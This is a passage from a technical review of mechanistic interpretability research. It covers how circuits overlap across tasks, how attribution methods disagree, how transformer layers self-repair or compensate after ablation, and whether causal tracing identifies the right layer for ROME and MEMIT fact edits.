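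Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of overlap figures, but Merullo and colleagues had other evidence. They scored only attention heads, so MLP blocks cannot account for the 78% overlap. They also point out that GPT-2 Small's known circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Finally, they took four heads that help with IOI but not with the colour task and made them work during the colour task as they do in IOI. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed in the way the IOI circuit predicts. This intervention supports a shared algorithm much better than a count of shared heads does.

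The same caution applies to the heads that Pandey found in both sycophancy and lying. Two lists of heads chosen at random would share about one head, so the overlap is far above chance. But this comparison does not rule out that the same heads would also rank highly on an unrelated task.

A head can also matter for two tasks and do something different in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that similar tasks share many of the heads that represent the task, while unrelated tasks often use different ones, and that even a shared head may produce a different output for each task. Changing a shared head's output on one task could therefore leave the other task unaffected, whereas ablating the head would affect both. Within one task, by contrast, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or worked examples,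 and they produced the same outputs.

Other recent results vary with the behaviour. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to reuse material from their prompt. Searches based on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a common core whose effect carried over to other relations. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared the top heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks and found limited overlap across tasks. Restoring 2,000 neurons chosen for one task usually produced the most recovery on that task.

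Tasks can also share an answer format, which is easy to mistake for shared reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments, where heads found on symbolic problems also affected problems in ordinary language. Both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads may weigh evidence or only handle the answer. Li and Subramani's RelP circuits for the colour questions overlapped strongly with those for both ARC sets (0.46 to 0.86), which use the same multiple-choice format.

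### Whether smaller units solve the problem

If components are too coarse, researchers can look for circuits of neurons or features instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that neurons are a good unit because circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of features extracted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. For a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small groups of neurons that handle particular steps, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

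Li and Subramani's results support half of this reply. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but on average only about 4% of an example's circuit was in the task circuit. Neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse for smaller circuits too, so neurons with tiny, noisy scores probably don't explain the low reuse alone. Such neurons could fill most of a circuit containing 10% of all neurons, which is about 24,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B.

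Ablating the neurons that recurred across examples of the indirect object identification (IOI) task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the 256 recurring features left every answer correct. But ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Averaging over examples would therefore miss the part of the computation that produces the answer.

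On all six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, the features behaved much like neurons:

| Unit | Mean reuse | Specificity gap (share of normal accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Components had no gap in this model (−0.2%), and their reuse was 91–100% on every task. Most of the features' advantage in reuse comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to study but no more specific. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one small model. The SAEs also missed up to 53% of the variance in a layer's activations, and ablating features left that remainder untouched.

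Overlap can also be measured by the connections between components. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median overlap in connections between two tasks was only 0.11, compared with an average overlap in components of 0.56 in Li and Subramani's study. The tasks and circuit sizes differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but tasks could well use the same blocks through different connections. Circuits with little overlap could still do related things, since circuits for grammatical tasks performed other grammatical tasks better than they performed tasks involving reasoning or facts.

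### When attribution methods disagree

The components found can depend more on the method than on the task. For the same examples, the component scores from EAP-IG and RelP had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Some of that contrast comes from the MLP blocks that fill EAP-IG's circuits, but the two methods still produce very different lists of components.

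The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods measure the same quantity, with the same baseline and path between inputs. Li and Subramani used the same prompts and output measure for both methods, but RelP took its gradient on the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averaged gradients over points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

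Versions of a single method can produce circuits that differ just as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing how EAP-IG combines scores and which replacement values it uses produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different prompt templates for the same task also activate different circuits, and warns that steering a circuit may have unpredictable effects on untested templates.

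Such differences are hard to interpret unless each circuit works on its own task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the connections had a median faithfulness of 0.90. For circuits found by plain EAP, 17 of 59 values were below 0.3, so we can learn little about the model by comparing these circuits with others.

Circuits that pass this check can still differ while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, but connections found in only one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.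 Repeating the search on words of similar frequency also gave different circuits.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised their search for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each ranked the right name higher every time when everything else was set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random circuits of those sizes would share.

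Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports several separate mechanisms for the same task, but their results leave some room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the second circuit depends on the connections it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it when left active. In either case, the second circuit's perfect score in isolation does not show that the intact model uses it.

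## Redundant layers and compensation after a layer is removed

When two parts of a model can each produce the same answer, testing one part at a time can give both of them a score of zero. Suppose that two layers write w₁ and w₂, which are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the output is

output = min(1, w₁ + w₂)

The clean output is 1, and either write alone would be enough to produce it.

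| Test | Result | What a researcher might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate either layer | Output stays at 1 | Neither layer matters |
| Ablate both layers | Output falls to 0 | The behaviour depends entirely on this pair |
| Restore either layer in the corrupted run | Output rises from 0 to 1 | The behaviour is localised at whichever layer was tested |
| Gradient at the clean input | 0 for both layers | Neither layer matters |
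| Integrated gradients | 0.5 for each layer | Each layer supplies half of the output |

The gradient is 0 because the writes add up to 2, so a small change to either one leaves the output at its cap of 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as both writes move from 0 to 1 together. The gradient is 1 until each write reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average is 0.5.

All five results are correct, but they lead to different interventions. Removing the behaviour requires changing both layers, but either layer is enough to restore it. A reader could wrongly conclude from the scores of 0.5 that removing one layer would halve the output.

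Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between removing and restoring a part a precise form:

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the example it is −1, since removing a layer has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1. The two effects can differ almost as much in a real model. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for IOI, the name-prediction task, restoring one name mover head in layer 9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Removing the same head lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth among the heads.

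Agreement between the two rankings of heads depends on the prompts. For subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained no repeated name. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with no repeated name was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears where the later layers respond linearly, and that its upper limit shrinks as the two runs' activations get closer. Closely matched prompts therefore make the tests agree, but they can also hide relevant parts. With only the names swapped, ranking by removal would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26.

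### Self-repair

In the example, w₂ stays at 1 when a researcher removes w₁. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the network change their outputs, which offsets some of the loss. Wang and colleagues found an early case in 2022, when they removed the name mover heads from the IOI circuit and "backup" heads made up for much of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the fall in that logit after they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also removes input to later layers.

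They then measured what every later layer contributed after the ablation. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention block made layer 20's attention block contribute much more. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Attention blocks did more of the compensating after early layers were ablated, while after layer 23 was ablated, nearly all the compensation came from MLP blocks suppressing the answer less. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The clearest case of self-repair was therefore mostly reduced suppression, with much less of it due to another layer taking over the ablated layer's role.

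Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla was trained without it. They suggested that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but called this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

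self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

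Some of it came from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scale factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then for a head with no later blocks to affect,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit.

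Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was an average, and 100% when it was zero. They also traced some self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote. The neurons involved varied by prompt, so they doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

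### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the signal λ of this "core" instead of deleting it, moving it from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). At each setting, they measured how much each of 81 downstream neurons and other directions contributed to the right verdict.

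If a part switches on only when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it always responds to the core in proportion, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of them, so these directions oppose the core in the intact model and oppose it less as the signal fades. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

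In the earlier three-layer toy network, layer 3 partly offsets layer 2's contribution to the output. Layer 2 has a direct effect of 2, but removing it lowers the output by only 1. By Rushing and Nanda's formula this is a self-repair of 1, even though layer 3 follows the same rule before and after the ablation and no backup mechanism has become active.

This is good evidence that counterweights are common among the directions tested, but weaker evidence that they explain self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and studied mainly one task. They also tried the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, and all seven acted as counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but this doesn't refute the earlier estimate of 30%,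 because swapping a neuron's value for its value on a nearly identical statement need not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a head usually does.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the same IOI heads as dormant backups. When they removed the three name movers, the margin between the right and the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

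To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the response offsets some of the loss. But the experiment can't distinguish backups from counterweights, because a counterweight held at its original output would also keep suppressing the answer. The eight heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they weren't entirely dormant.

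Heads labelled "backup" do not all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four backup heads that most resemble name movers. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they are not replacements in the usual sense. Another of the eight backup heads, in layer 10, fits the description better, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. One in layer 11 went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

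### Deleting and swapping whole layers

If models self-repair, they should still work after losing a layer, and they usually do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer except the first barely raised a transformer's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Earlier research found the same pattern in image models with skip connections, which let information bypass each layer as the residual stream does.

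Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. Without any retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Lad and colleagues suggest that models work in four stages:

- Detokenisation, in which the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into representations of larger units.
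- Feature engineering, in which the model refines features of the task and of the things mentioned.
- Prediction ensembling, which starts around halfway, when the residual states begin to line up with the vocabulary.
- Residual sharpening, in which the last layer removes features that add noise to the prediction.

Swapping two adjacent layers may do little damage because both still add their outputs to the residual stream, and each layer's input only gains or loses the other's output. Minor damage is consistent with several layers sharing a stage of processing, but swapping alone can't establish what the stages do.

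In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts looked at what skipping a layer does to the layers after it. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems, chosen because earlier studies had found mathematics unusually sensitive to missing layers. In one such study, researchers removed half of a model's layers with little loss on a general-knowledge test but not on maths. For each skipped layer, Csordás and colleagues measured how much every later layer's write changed:

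relative change = length of (original write − write after the skip) / length of the original write

Each effect was measured as the largest value over all tokens and prompts, to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed what later layers wrote, and skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet layers in both halves were about equally important for the model's output probabilities. The second-half layers seem to contribute usefully to the prediction without producing much that later layers use.

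The contrast was sharper in the effects on later tokens. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Logit lens results suggested the same division, because the residual states began to approach the final prediction at around the midpoint. The size of each write relative to the residual stream also dropped there, but rose again in the last few layers.

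Csordás and colleagues then checked whether models use later layers more on harder problems. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. The average did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions, although they tested only 20 examples per level. They also trained linear maps from the residual states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen 2.5 14B. States at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. However, small models that they trained from scratch on maths problems did use more layers for later steps, so fixed depth isn't inherent in transformers.

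The weak links between late layers are compatible with the strong compensation that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 of 32, because the two studies measured different things in different models. A layer's write has thousands of dimensions, so it can change a lot along the one direction that affects the answer's logit while its overall length hardly changes.

### Whether a layer that can be deleted is unimportant

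A model can still perform a task after a layer is deleted for at least three reasons. The layer may contribute nothing to the task, another layer may already write the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Accuracy can also stay the same when none of these holds, because if the right answer leads by 2.57 logits, the model will still output it after deletion reduces that lead by 2. Robustness to deletion is therefore weak evidence that a layer is unimportant, even for the prompts tested.

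Comparing the layer's direct effect with the fall in the logit difference shows whether something offsets the loss. If the direct effect is large and the fall is small, a researcher can repeat the deletion with all later writes and the normalisation factor held at their original values. If the output then falls by the full direct effect, the later layers' response was compensating. In the min(1, w₁ + w₂) example, holding w₂ at 1 leaves the output at 1 because the second layer never responded to the deletion, and only deleting both layers reveals that kind of redundancy.

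A layer that contributes nothing is a poor place to intervene for any purpose. A redundant layer is a poor place to remove a behaviour, because another layer would preserve it, but it may be a good place to add one. If later layers compensate for changes to earlier ones, they may also partly cancel an added vector.

### Testing layers together

The most direct remedy is to ablate several parts at once and compare the result with ablating random sets of the same size. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) shows why this control is needed. In ten small four-layer models trained to sort numbers, Ye identified parts with large weight gradients but little individual effect. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

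Ye describes this as 14 times the predicted damage, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss for one part instead of the sum. Across the ten models, 35 attention heads were in this category, an average of 3.5 per model. If those were the parts removed, their separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be roughly four times that sum. Ye also doesn't report results for removing random sets of the same size. The evidence for redundancy is still fairly strong, and it shows that gradients can be too high or too low. They are zero for the redundant layers in the min(1, w₁ + w₂) example, but in Ye's models they were too high for heads in the second layer and too low for heads in the last.

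Gong and colleagues use a stricter control. Their method starts with a set of parts to remove and scores every other part by how much its own effect grows:

score = size of effect with the set removed − size of effect in the intact model

This score separated the eight documented backups from other heads at 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Starting from those sets, the method reached only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

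This takes two ablated runs for each candidate, plus two shared reference runs, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. But someone has to supply the starting set, and the results were weaker beyond the documented circuit. Across twelve other cases, the score's average rank correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.12. In tests on eight other models, adding the heads chosen by the score to a circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

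Without a starting set, one can ablate every pair of layers and compute

pair interaction = loss from removing both − sum of the losses from removing each

Removing every possible pair of the 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B takes 3,160 tests and can still miss redundancy. If the output is min(1, w₁ + w₂ + w₃), removing any one or two of the three layers changes nothing, so their effect shows only when all three are removed. There are 82,160 sets of three. Starting with neighbouring layers would take far fewer tests, because there are only 79 such pairs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this shortcut, since the "OR gates" it identified in the IOI circuit, where either input is enough, usually joined functions in nearby layers.

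Interactions between large groups can be just as important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was ablated, so their score has no single correct sign.

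Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over all such contexts. Imagine adding the layers to an empty model one at a time. A layer's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins, taken over every possible order. In the min(1, w₁ + w₂) example, whichever layer joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.5. But so do the layers in two quite different models:

| Output | Loss from removing one layer | Loss from removing both | Pair interaction | Shapley value of each |
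|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, w₁ + w₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (w₁ + w₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| w₁ × w₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients also give 0.5 in every row. Both methods give redundant layers some credit, but neither can predict the effect of changing one layer.

Exact Shapley values also take too much computation for large models. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a figure of 32 × 2³² evaluations for 32 layers. Because the same sets of layers recur, storing and reusing results would reduce this to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Researchers therefore estimate the values, as in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024). Sampling 100 random orders, for example, would take about 3,200 runs per prompt. Most of those runs would use a model with many layers missing, so the average would reflect the behaviour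 of badly damaged models more than that of the intact one.

Learned masks avoid listing the combinations, though they require the training described earlier, but the penalty on the number of parts kept causes a problem when layers are redundant. In the min(1, w₁ + w₂) example, any two mask values that add up to 1 fully preserve the output, so training can keep one layer and discard the other. The mask would correctly identify a layer that is enough to produce the behaviour, but a researcher who used it to remove the behaviour would leave the second layer untouched, and that layer could still produce it.

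## Editing weights at the layer an attribution points to

Factual recall allows a direct test of whether the layer an attribution identifies is the right one to edit, because researchers have both traced facts through a model's layers and edited the weights in those layers.

### From tracing facts to changing one matrix

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual state after layer 15 at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 of those points. The effect of restoring MLP block outputs at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks.

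A residual state's score doesn't show which blocks contribute to its effect. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests this by restoring each state again while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their values from the noised run. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, and states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The early states seem to matter because MLP blocks in the middle layers later use them.

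Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLP blocks read the subject's name and write facts about it into the residual stream, and that attention later carries the facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

They built ROME (rank-one model editing) to test this account by changing a single matrix. An MLP block has two matrices. The first produces the activations of the block's neurons, and the second, W, turns those activations into the vector that the block writes. ROME treats W as a memory, in which the input is a key that identifies the subject and the output is a value that holds what the model recalls about it. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

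1. Find the key k. The researcher runs the model on short random texts that end with "The Eiffel Tower" and averages the neuron activations at the last token.
2. Find the value v. Gradient descent searches for a vector that would make the model answer "Rome" if the block wrote it at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were.
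3. Change W so that it returns v for k while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

W new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the block receives on ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new W by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of one vector.

For example, let W be the single row (2, 5), let C be the identity matrix, and let the subject's key be (1, 0), for which W returns 2. To make it return 3, the formula changes W to (3, 5). A subject whose key is (0, 1) still gets 5. A subject whose key is (0.6, 0.8) used to get 5.2 and now gets 5.8, because its key overlaps with the edited one. An edit can therefore also change the output for similar subjects.

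Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the correct answer was more likely than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

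In the second step, the search for v runs through all the later layers, including any self-repair, so its target is a vector that works from whichever layer the researcher picked. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the model's output can be controlled from that layer, but the model may have stored the original fact elsewhere.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together by spreading the change across several MLP blocks. In GPT-J, they edited layers 3 to 8, where holding the MLP blocks to their noisy values changed the causal tracing results most.

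MEMIT first finds the residual state that the subject's last token would need after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then updates layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, with layer 8 supplying the rest. If every update worked exactly, each layer would supply a sixth of the original gap. In practice, a change at layer 3 alters the input to layer 4, so the method recomputes the activations after each step.

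Within a layer, MEMIT solves for all the facts at once. It balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, whereas ROME forces W to return each new value exactly. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer remained more probable than the new one 73.7% of the time. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures.

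Both projects also tested whether the location of the edit mattered. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the subject's last token at the 18th layer, close to the peak in causal tracing. For MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues compared four sets of layers inside the traced range with one set of late layers. Edits to the late layers did considerably worse, as did edits to attention blocks. Because only one set was outside the range, the comparison is weak evidence of where the usable layers end.

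The best layer also depended on the editing method. ROME edited layer 5 of GPT-J by default, but layer 21 worked best when researchers fine-tuned a single layer of the same model to insert one fact. Causal tracing scores don't depend on the editing method, so they can't identify the best layer for both.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

These location tests averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could also tell a researcher where to edit a particular fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace each answer with a false one at nine of the model's 28 layers. (They number the layers from 1, so their layer 6 is ROME's default layer 5.) Their main measure of success was

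rewrite score = (probability of the false answer after editing − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 2% to 99% scores 0.99, because it achieves 97 of the 98 percentage points available. This score was compared with the tracing effect at the same layer, measured as the share of the lost probability that was recovered.

Hase and colleagues found that facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, although they should be if facts are best edited where the model stores them. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

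One possible reason is that the two procedures have different goals. Tracing starts from a noisy input and recovers the true answer, while the edit starts from a normal input and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. With a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the five problems are:

| Problem | Input | Aim of the edit | Most variance that tracing added (percentage points) |
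|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer that the model gives under noise more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Noisy subject | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 |

The last column gives the highest figure among four methods: ROME, MEMIT on five layers, and fine-tuning on one layer or five. Tracing helped noticeably only with fact forcing, which uses the same kind of input as tracing and has the same aim. Few people would want to make such an edit. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

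The conclusion held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of facts, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects looked most concentrated, tracing added 0.2 points to the variance explained in ROME's rewrite scores.

### How much variance there was to explain

ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last. Because almost every edit succeeded, there was little variation in success for any measure to predict.

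The last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. Hase and colleagues report that predictions from the layer alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.073. The square of that error, 0.0053, is the 5.3% of the variance that the layer leaves unexplained, so the total variance is about 0.10. Now suppose that edits at the last layer score 0 and edits at the other eight layers score 0.98. This difference alone would produce a variance of

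1/9 × 8/9 × 0.98² ≈ 0.095

or about 95% of the total. A score near 0 is also what one should expect there. ROME changes what the MLP block writes at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention head remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt.

The 94.7% figure therefore doesn't show that editing layer 5 is much better than editing layer 21. Tracing could explain only the remaining 5.3 percentage points. The correlation of −0.13 comes from layer 6, where scores averaged 99%, so it describes small differences among edits that nearly all worked.

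The scores on rephrased prompts provide a better test because they vary more. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of their variance, tracing alone explained 0.1%, and the two together explained 30.3%. Tracing therefore added only 2.4 points, although the choice of layer left most of the variance unexplained. Even this gain doesn't show that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger, because the regression estimated the relationship separately for each layer, and it could be positive or negative. At most layers, an overall score that averaged success on the original prompt, rephrased prompts and similar subjects fell slightly as the tracing effect rose. These results support Hase and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than their headline figure does.

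Their analysis leaves one gap. It compares different facts at the same layer, but someone choosing where to edit has to compare different layers for the same fact. The two comparisons can disagree, as in this made-up example:

| | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Edit score, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 9 | Edit score, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fact B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

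For each fact, the layer with the stronger tracing effect is the better one to edit. At each layer, however, fact A has the stronger effect but the lower edit score, because it is harder to edit everywhere. The regressions contain no term for how hard each fact is to edit, so they could miss a relationship of this kind. Comparing layers separately for each fact would show whether one exists. For ROME's rewrite scores, the answer would make little practical difference, since even a perfect choice of layer could gain only a few points over layer 6.

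### A usable region or the right layer for a fact

The average results from ROME and MEMIT support the claim that causal tracing finds a region where edits usually work. Hase and colleagues found evidence against the claim that it finds the best layer to edit for a given fact, but they accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of MLP blocks at the last token of the subject.

The evidence locates the upper end of the region better than it distinguishes between the layers inside it. An edit at the subject's last token has to be made at an early enough layer for attention to carry the result to later tokens, and tracing can show roughly at which layers that transfer happens. For many individual facts, the effect peaked at layers other than layer 6, yet editing near layer 6 worked for them too. A strong average effect at layer 6 therefore doesn't mean that most facts are stored there.

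Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up in the residual stream, so what an edit adds at one layer can outweigh what a different layer already adds. Suppose layer 17 adds 6 to the logit of "Spain", and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Sweden". If no other layer responds, the logit of "Sweden" ends up 4 higher, even though layer 17 still adds 6 to "Spain".

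This is close to Meng, Bau and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle MLP block could store any fact. The finding that each fact doesn't need its own layer therefore weakens the case for choosing a layer from each fact's trace more than it weakens their account of storage. But ROME also succeeds well outside the middle layers, which suggests that overriding a fact is different from storing one.

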